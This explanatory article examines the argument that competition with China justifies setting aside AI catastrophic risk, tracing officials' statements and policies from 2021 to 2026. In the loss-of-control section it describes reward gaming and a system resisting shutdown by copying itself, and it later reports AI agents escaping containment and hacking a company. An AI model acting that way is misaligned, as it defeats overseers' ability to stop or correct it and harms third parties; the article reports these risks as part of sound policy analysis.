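# Competition with China as a reason officials give for setting aside AI catastrophic risk

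## What does the argument claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

When warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, American officials and technology executives often answer that safety rules or a slowdown would let China take the lead. President Donald Trump gave a short version of this answer on 10 September 2026, when reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. His concern was that "if we don't win AI" the United States would be "put in a very bad position" (Mason, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, Bloomberg, 2026). The L.A. Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) has "win in AI" instead of "win AI".

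The competition argument is that the United States should reject AI safety rules or a slowdown because either would let China catch up or take the lead.

### The danger behind the warnings

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intent. Writers set different thresholds for catastrophe. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does morally comparable harm. Besides rogue machines, their list of dangers includes a small group using perfectly obedient AI to seize power, and a war that one state starts to stop another from building such a system first.

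Much of the worry concerns systems more capable than today's frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, and a few researchers maintain that it already exists. Superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

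Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding some stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when the behaviour looks right, many goals could have produced it, so the developers may not know which one they have instilled. The alignment problem is the problem of getting a system to pursue the intended goals. A misaligned system can do harm without being hostile. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, so a sufficiently clever system has a reason to resist shutdown, for instance by copying itself onto other machines.

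Many of the people who warn of this build the technology. In 2023 a large group of leading experts, many of them independent of the industry, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to establish international safeguards so that countries could slow automated AI research together. The question to Trump followed the resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and who accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), Hubinger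 thinks the threat from today's models is low but worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves.

These are judgements by informed people, and nobody can measure the probability directly. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar that concluded extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction.

### Four premises

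Spelled out, the competition argument has four premises.

1. China will not hold back.
2. Safety rules slow American developers.
3. The American lead is small enough for that delay to matter.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that the rules remove.

If all four are true, the United States should reject the rules. Critics have reconstructed the argument in similar ways. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds three assumptions in it: that a period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows development enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the assumption that the rival is racing too, since otherwise there is no urgent need to race.

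**China's conduct.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The payoffs below list the United States first and China second, and only their ranking matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
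| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. On these payoffs, racing is the better choice for the United States whether or not China races. The premise about China matters mainly because it rules out the outcome where both countries hold back, in which both do better than if both race.

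The payoffs are open to dispute, though. Suppose, for illustration, that racing is dangerous enough to cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. In this second game, the United States does best to hold back if China holds back and to race if China races. The argument then depends almost entirely on its premise about China, and a mistaken belief that China is racing would be enough to start a race that neither side wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that China is such an opponent and point out that American conduct affects what China does.

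The argument assumes that safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the competition with China, and this has to be established separately for each rule. Rules range from a duty to disclose test results to a licence that a developer must obtain before training a model. An audit that runs alongside development might cause very little delay, whereas a ban on training delays it for as long as the ban lasts.

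In the same exchange, Trump put the American lead at about a year and called that "a lot". If he is right, a rule that delays American developers by two months would still leave them about ten months ahead, and a defender of the argument has to explain why cutting the lead to ten months would be dangerous.

The usual explanation is that a lead in the race could become permanent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the view behind it the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI eventually to do most of the work of AI research. The leader's systems would then improve themselves faster than the follower's, and even a small lead would grow until it was impossible to close. This would give the leader a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to overpower every other state. Someone who believes this has good reason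 to worry about a delay of even a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing would be much less bad if the leader could not gain such an advantage, because the other nations could jointly resist the leader and might catch up in time.

For the argument to hold, the United States' lead must be fragile enough today for a modest rule to endanger it, but the lead gained by avoiding the rule must last. These conditions are in some tension, though self-reinforcing AI progress would reconcile them. If leads stay easy to erode, then, as Abiri objects, the country gives up protection in exchange for a lead of a few months.

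**The comparison of harms.** People often state the last premise as if the choice lay between a Chinese lead and a catastrophe. No rule makes either outcome certain or impossible, so the real comparison is between two changes in probability. Let *a* be the amount by which a rule raises the chance of a Chinese lead, and *b* the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Let *L* and *C* be the harm that each would do. Leaving aside the rule's other effects, it is a bad bargain when

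*a* × *L* > *b* × *C*.

In an invented example, a rule raises the chance of a Chinese lead by five percentage points and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one. Rejecting the rule makes sense only if a catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. The premises about China's conduct, the burden of rules and the size of the lead determine *a*, the increase in the chance of a Chinese lead.

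Defenders of the argument can also say that *L* is enormous, because an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage might make totalitarian rule permanent and worldwide. They can say that *b* is small as well. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the reasoning, slower AI progress would also slow safety work, because alignment researchers need advanced models to study and may come to use them as research assistants.

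### Three forms of the argument

Speakers run together three positions that differ over *b*, the protection that a rule buys.

In the **no-risk form**, *b* is zero. If there is no catastrophe to prevent, only the race matters, and slowing it does harm without any benefit. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying, "You're not all going to be dead in 10 years," and notes that Trump has called such fears a "hoax".

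This position is harder to hold alongside the claim that the race will decide who rules the world. Amadori and colleagues find that experts who expect AI to be a powerful but ordinary technology tend to expect neither world domination nor human extinction. Those who predict domination and those who predict extinction largely agree about how capable AI will become and how soon, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. Someone who thinks the race is all-important and the danger imaginary is therefore assuming that the operators will keep control and that nobody will misuse the AI. They could instead claim that AI brings only ordinary commercial and military advantages, but then it matters much less who is ahead.

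The **lesser-evil form** of the argument accepts that the risk is real but holds that a Chinese lead would be worse. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas came close to this when he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." (He is also working on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, so the remark should not be read as opposition to all rules.) Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, draw a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials who reason this way might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

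In the **safe-leader form**, the risk is real and only a leading America can manage it. *b* may then be negative, because a rule that costs the United States its lead lets someone less careful take over and so makes a catastrophe more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work when the danger was greatest, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Coxon attributes similar reasoning to Anthropic, but about rival developers in general rather than China. In Coxon's account, the company believes that nobody else will act responsibly, so it must get there first.

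Unlike the other two, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to slow down at some point, but he objects to using up its lead too early. His case therefore depends on the forecast that the United States will actually use its lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### Three targets

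It also matters what the argument is used to oppose. The L.A. Times reports that the big American AI developers object to regulation because, they say, it would hold them back against China. "Regulation" could mean several quite different things here.

One use of the argument is to oppose any binding rule on developers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would place independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for emergencies. As described, the bill would not require any company to stop building. An opponent who invokes China therefore has to show that auditors would cause real delay, and the dispute is mostly about how much rules would slow developers.

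Another is a **development pause**, a halt to building more capable AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026 in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*, the bill would suspend the development of very advanced AI until the federal government sets safety standards. The competition argument is strongest against a pause, which slows developers by design. How much of the lead over China a pause would use up depends on its length. If China continues at full speed, a six-month halt uses up half of a twelve-month lead, and an open-ended halt eventually uses up all of it.

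The last target is an **international agreement** to stop AI development or deliberately slow it. If both countries slow down equally, the American lead stays roughly the same, and the objection about lost time no longer applies. The remaining objection is that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. Abiri reports that Washington rejects a global pause and strict multilateral limits on the ground that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. To support that position, one has to show that China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped, and that other countries could not reliably catch it doing so. China's rapid development now is not enough to show this, because the United States is also developing AI quickly.

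Evidence against one form of the argument may leave another untouched, as an incident from the summer of 2026 shows. In July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked a private company. This is evidence against the view that loss of control is a fantasy. But a senator who already accepts the danger and fears Beijing more can hear this without changing his mind, because it has no bearing on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Someone who trusts a leading American developer to be safe may even see it as a reason to keep the most careful developers ahead. Testing that belief requires looking at what American developers do after such an incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in September that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and that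 he hoped other companies would do the same.

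## What have presidents and national-security officials said?

American officials had made most of the competition argument before the first prominent call to slow AI down. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, delivered its final report to Congress and the president. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition" that was intensifying the rivalry with China. They considered China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They also saw a contest of values, because China was using AI for surveillance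 and repression at home and increasingly abroad.

Schmidt and Work already made three of the argument's four claims: China is pressing ahead, the American lead is thin, and a Chinese lead would be dangerous. They did not make the fourth, that safety rules slow American developers. They complained instead that the government adopted AI too slowly and spent too little on it. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip-making, and a new technology council to build a national strategy. The dangers they listed were disinformation, cyberattacks and cheap drones turned into "smart weapons". In all of these, people deliberately use AI against the United States. More American AI is a plausible defence against such attacks, but much less obviously a defence against a system that escapes its developers' control.

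Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission also thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

The Biden administration took a harder line on trade with China. For years officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in semiconductors. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* places this remark at the start of a new strategy. On 7 October the administration announced export controls that limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Export controls protect the American lead by slowing China, so they are compatible with safety rules at home, and the Biden administration had both.

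### The answer to the 2023 call for a pause

In the spring of 2023, officials first cited competition with foreign adversaries as a reason to oppose an AI safety proposal. In March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many academics signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied on 3 May at a conference in Baltimore. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reports the remark in slightly different words and adds that Sherman suggested a global halt would be virtually impossible.

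Sherman named no country in that sentence; Nextgov's reporter specified Russia and China. Three weeks later, Sherman repeated the point at a geospatial intelligence conference in St. Louis, where C4ISRNET (2023) paraphrased him as saying that a pause risked ceding AI supremacy to China or Russia.

Two other defence officials agreed with him at the Baltimore conference. According to MeriTalk, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who directed the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, told reporters that a pause would be a mistake "because our adversaries will not be pausing". Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that "if we stopped for six months, we're going to lose that leadership."

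Martell's version is the most exact, since it implies that the American lead in May 2023 was shorter than six months. DefenseScoop's account of his speech gives no estimate of how far behind China was, so his audience had to take this on trust. Sherman's claim that rivals would carry on is easier to accept if only Americans halt. To argue against a global halt, he needed the stronger claim that nobody could get China to join, and neither outlet reports an argument for it.

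None of the three was defending unrestricted development. Martell said he was "scared to death" of generative AI, which produces text and images. He feared that people would trust its output too much, and he wanted providers to build in safeguards and ways to check that output. But he explicitly set aside the fear that something like Skynet, the rogue machine of the *Terminator* films, was on its way. He therefore held the no-risk form of the argument only about loss of control.

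### Biden's team, in private and on the record

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Tech Policy Press' *Rein In Tech, But Beat China* notes that the order drew partly on concern that future AI systems could create catastrophic risks.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column from the last days of Biden's term, gives a rather different picture of the administration's priorities. It reports that every background conversation with Biden's "high command" came back to China. The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private they were unusually blunt that "nothing else matters", in the column's paraphrase, and that every move aimed to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

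No official is on record as saying that sentence. It comes from background conversations, in which reporters may use what officials say without naming them, and the word "basically" indicates that the reporters were condensing several of these conversations into their own phrase. The concerns they list as secondary also do not include catastrophe. We therefore cannot tell from the column how Biden's officials ranked competition with China against the danger of losing control of AI.

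Sullivan did speak on the record for the same column, and his position was more balanced. "I personally am not an AI doomer," he said, but added that "we've got to manage the downside risks". He warned that extremely powerful weapons could spread into many hands. He also said Trump should try to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on a global framework for AI. Biden and Xi had taken a small step in November 2024, when they jointly affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year after leaving office, Sullivan argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers.

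So even if the Axios paraphrase is accurate, Biden's officials did not conclude that competition with China was a reason to set aside catastrophic risk from AI. They tried to hold China back with export controls, imposed some requirements on American developers, and talked to Beijing about one narrow risk.

### "Global AI dominance"

Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office, and on 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything the advisers found that stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

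The text does not mention China, or any catastrophic risk that the old order might have reduced. Trump's stated reasons were that some existing policies obstructed innovation and that AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The text still applies the competition argument, because keeping a safety measure depended on whether it obstructed American dominance, regardless of how much protection it gave.

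Vice President JD Vance took this message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. His main complaint about regulation was that too much of it could kill the industry just as it was taking off, a concern that would apply even without competition from China. Separately, he cautioned other governments against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes.

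The race is much more prominent in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump ordered in January 2025 and the White House published on 23 July. The plan presents AI as a contest for global dominance that the United States has to win, as it won the space race. It proposes removing federal rules that hinder AI and steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws.

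Yet the plan also acknowledges that developers understand the inner workings of advanced AI poorly, and it proposes research on how to interpret and control such systems. It calls for the government to test frontier models for national-security dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to enforce export controls on chips more strictly. These measures take developers little time, so someone who accepts the competition argument can consistently support them. The plan is evidence that the administration saw some of the danger and wanted to deal with it by means other than binding rules.

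### An order withdrawn and then signed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos put this approach under strain. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of the big banks. Some of Trump's allies began pressing for a way to get such models to trusted defenders before attackers could use them, and the White House prepared an executive order.

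Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report that he cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, also quotes him as saying of the order, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

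The order Trump postponed was already mild. People familiar with it told reporters that it would set up a voluntary framework under which the government could look at models before release, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of them also said the signing was delayed because several technology executives could not attend, so competition with China may have been a convenient excuse. If Trump meant what he said, this is the furthest the argument about China has gone in practice, since he used it against a scheme that any company could decline to join.

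Two days earlier, Vance had described the trade-off more carefully. He said Trump wanted to win the race against every other country, but "we also want to make sure that we're protecting people", and he spoke of trying "to balance that safety against innovation". This is close to the comparison of harms that the argument requires, but he didn't say how much of either the administration would give up for the other.

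Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) calls it a shift away from the administration's hands-off approach.

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
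2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

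Trump added a clause saying that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. In the opening section, he credited American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He did not name China here either.

The possible delay is small compared with the lead that officials claim. Thirty days is a twelfth of the one-year lead that Trump claims. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported in May that Commerce Department analysts put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and 30 days is about an eighth of that gap. These fractions overstate the effect on the lead, because 30 days is the maximum and a developer can keep working on its next model while the government examines the current one.

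The protection is also narrow. Only cyber capabilities make a model "covered", so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a biological weapon or for resisting its developers' control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety (such as getting systems to respect human values) to AI security (such as defending them against cyberattack). It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give government testers access to major new models. The new framework could add developers without such agreements, if they chose to take part.

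### The answer to the companies' slowdown proposal

At an event held by the news site Breitbart on 8 September, Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times article *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. Bessent, a US cabinet member, was saying on the record roughly what Axios had attributed to unnamed Biden officials. However, his remarks seem to have been aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, not at anyone proposing safety rules.

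Bessent's statement would be a very weak argument against such rules. It implies that a Chinese lead would do practically unlimited harm, so even a tiny increase in the chance of one looks unacceptable. But human extinction would be at least as final, so the case for or against a given rule depends on how much it changes the probability of each outcome, which Bessent did not discuss.

Trump dismissed the danger of extinction from AI on 13 September. The day before, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that AI companies accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and several of his rivals agreed. When reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked Trump about the proposal, he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to an Associated Press story carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check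 AI* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails" but didn't specify any. He also said the warnings came from "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

Trump was blunter on 14 September in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang's audience at a Los Angeles conference could hear the call. "It's a hoax," Trump said, and "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

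These statements combine two forms of the argument that are hard to reconcile. "Things that won't happen" is the no-risk form, but the Associated Press also reports him as saying that winning would help address the risks of AI, which is the safe-leader form. A leader cannot reduce a risk that does not exist. He may have had lesser dangers in mind, such as crime or lost jobs. In that case, he sees winning as the answer to those dangers and has no answer to loss of control because he does not think it will happen. Evidence about the size of the American lead would then hardly affect his view of catastrophe, though evidence that AI systems can escape control might.

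David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, made a different objection. He said Amodei's proposal "smacked of" regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to shut out newer rivals. If the companies' unreleased models frightened them, he argued, they could slow down on their own. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he told them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His objection is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because it assumes the rules would ruin the big AI companies rather than help them.

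Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning that officials apply to China. Sherman argued in 2023 that stopping alone is foolish when rivals carry on. An AI company that slows down alone has the same problem with its competitors, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. The American government could make a rule that binds all American companies at once, whereas nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. Such a rule would still leave Chinese companies free, but that is an objection to any American slowdown, including the voluntary ones Sacks said he supported.

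Bessent gave the administration's most developed answer on 15 September, before the House Financial Services Committee. He testified that the Treasury had been "working on safety nonstop" since the release of Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the best guarantee of safety was to make AI developers liable for what they build, and that Congress should refuse the labs "a blank check on liability". Amodei's plan asked for less than that, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies.

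His position is a real alternative to both a slowdown and licensing. Liability gives a careless developer a reason to take more care, and it need not delay a release because it requires no advance approval. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does little more to deter a disaster that kills millions than one that only bankrupts the company, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to sue in.

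At the same hearing, Bessent explained why the lead mattered. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He said the administration wanted to keep AI growing at "the optimal growth rate", which accounts for both safety and innovation. This position is more moderate than Trump's because it leaves open that the fastest rate may not be the best.

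He also wanted more American open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, as a way to "push back against China". *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) links this to his complaint about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bessent called "distillation" a polite term for stealing. A week earlier, the FBI and two other security agencies had accused Chinese companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek of distilling American models on a huge scale, potentially with their government's knowledge. Open models may win American companies users around the world, but they will not keep American techniques from Chinese developers, who could download the models as easily as anyone else.

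On 21 September Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat to an American victory. At the United Nations he then ruled out any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). His words express an objection to international control itself, which would remain even if reliable verification answered the usual worry that China would cheat on an agreement. He did not object to every arrangement with Beijing, though. On 20 September Bessent had proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The administration evidently took some of AI's dangers seriously enough to want China to warn it about them.

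On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

With this accord and Executive Order 14409, the administration has accepted outside testing and outside auditors on the condition that both remain voluntary. Competition with China does not easily explain that condition. A voluntary audit takes as long as a mandatory one, so if all six companies keep their word, the delay is much the same. A supporter of the voluntary approach can say that a licensing office might develop a backlog, and that companies can quickly drop a voluntary commitment if China starts to catch up. But being able to drop commitments quickly is also the main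 drawback, because a company that is losing ground to any competitor has the most reason to drop its safety commitments and perhaps the most need for them.

### Selling chips to the rival

The administration's decisions since 2025 on selling advanced chips to China have been less consistent than its concern about the US lead would suggest. If that lead is so valuable that a voluntary 30-day review could be a "blocker", one would expect the administration to be at least as strict about chip sales that could help China catch up. Bessent told the House committee that AI runs on advanced chips, in which the United States has a substantial lead, and that keeping those chips from other countries "is very important".

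Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to fit within Biden's export limits for China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell even this chip there, which halted the trade. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the American government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set terms that required officials to review each application and capped shipments to China at half of Nvidia's US sales of the same chip.

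Deliveries fell far short of what these decisions allowed, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, but about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, after the trade had become legal again. In August 2026 the company still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

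Critics in both parties charged that the sales would give away the American lead. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, was still arguing in May 2026 against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, Axios reported. Sullivan, who had helped design the original controls, admitted that his team had never allowed for the possibility that the United States itself would roll them back. The critics reason that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, and that each chip sold eases the shortage a little. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, links Chinese developers' reliance on distillation to this shortage. ChinaTechNews.com puts Chinese computing power at about a tenth of the American total.

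Officials replied that the chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to it, while keeping the best chips for itself. On this view, Chinese companies would otherwise buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips would improve with the extra money and customers.

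The idea is older than the chip decisions. Sullivan recalled that the investor Marc Andreessen had urged him to consider whether AI applications around the world would run on "American rails" or another country's, and Sullivan thought this was a fair point. Axios' June column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Trump's strategy in similar terms: other countries need AI and must choose between American and Chinese systems, so the United States should bring them onto its own. This reasoning is fairly convincing for countries that cannot build their own chips. It is less convincing for China, whose government is paying to replace American chips and has told companies to hold back from buying them. China can use imported chips to train its models now and still switch to domestic ones later.

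One can consistently defend both the sales and Bessent's testimony by saying that the United States withholds its newest chips and sells older ones. A Chinese developer with H200s would still be at a disadvantage to an American one with the chips that succeed them. The low deliveries also support this defence because they do little damage to the American lead, although they create little Chinese dependence on American chips.

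Officials mean different things by winning, depending on the policy under discussion. When they oppose safety rules, they mean keeping a lead in capability, measured in months, and they treat any delay as a threat to it. In defending chip sales, they mean a larger share of the world market, and they accept that China will gain some computing power in exchange. Either goal may be reasonable. But an administration that will give up part of its lead for revenue and market share cannot also hold that safety never justifies doing so. To reject a particular rule, it would have to show that the rule would reduce the lead more than the chip sales do, or bring less benefit.

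## What did the 2024 congressional commission recommend, and on what evidence?

The Biden and Trump administrations both left private companies to build frontier models. On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won his second term, a congressional commission proposed that the government itself organise and fund a race to AGI.

Congress created the commission, formally the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), in October 2000. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization around then and wanted to monitor both China and the executive branch. The four party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three members. Democratic senator Chuck Schumer chose Kuiken, his former adviser, and Speaker Mike Johnson chose Leland Miller, who runs a firm that collects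 data on the Chinese economy.

The commission can only advise Congress and cannot fund a programme or make rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* notes its reputation for a generally hard line on China. Its advice carries some weight because both parties support it. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) reports that all 12 members voted for the report, and that they placed the AGI project first among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations. They voted on the report as a whole, so we cannot tell how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

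### What the commissioners asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation, which includes two specific measures, comes from *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the commission's 2024 annual report.

Among other things, the commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to fund the contracts, but did not say how much money to provide. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build a data centre in the hope of government orders.

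The other measure is a "DX" rating from the Pentagon for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can attach one of two priority ratings to orders. DO orders go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. A company that receives a rated order for something it normally supplies must generally accept it and deliver on time, even if other customers have to wait. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers.

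Suppose a manufacturer can build ten large electrical transformers this year. Power companies have ordered six, the Navy has ordered four with a DO rating, and the AGI project orders eight with a DX rating. If all the delivery dates clash, the AGI project gets its eight, the Navy gets two and the power companies get none. The Pentagon therefore keeps the DX rating for a small number of programmes, such as nuclear missiles. Extending it to AI would help the project wherever it was held up by a queue for equipment, but other buyers would have to wait longer.

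The commissioners did not say which agency should run the project or when it should finish. They also attached no safety conditions, such as tests before deployment or research on how to control the resulting system.

The commission's definition of its goal, AGI, is also hard to use. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first half of the definition but fail the second, which comes close to describing superintelligence. (MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the second half with "usurp" instead of "surpass".) Officials running a project on this definition could not be sure when they had achieved AGI. The ambiguity also matters for safety, because many warnings about loss of control concern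 systems far more capable than people.

### The evidence about China

The chapter draws on published sources, consultations with experts and a February 2024 hearing chaired by commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, the published testimony of a witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers China's AI investment, its main AI institutions and how it governs the technology.

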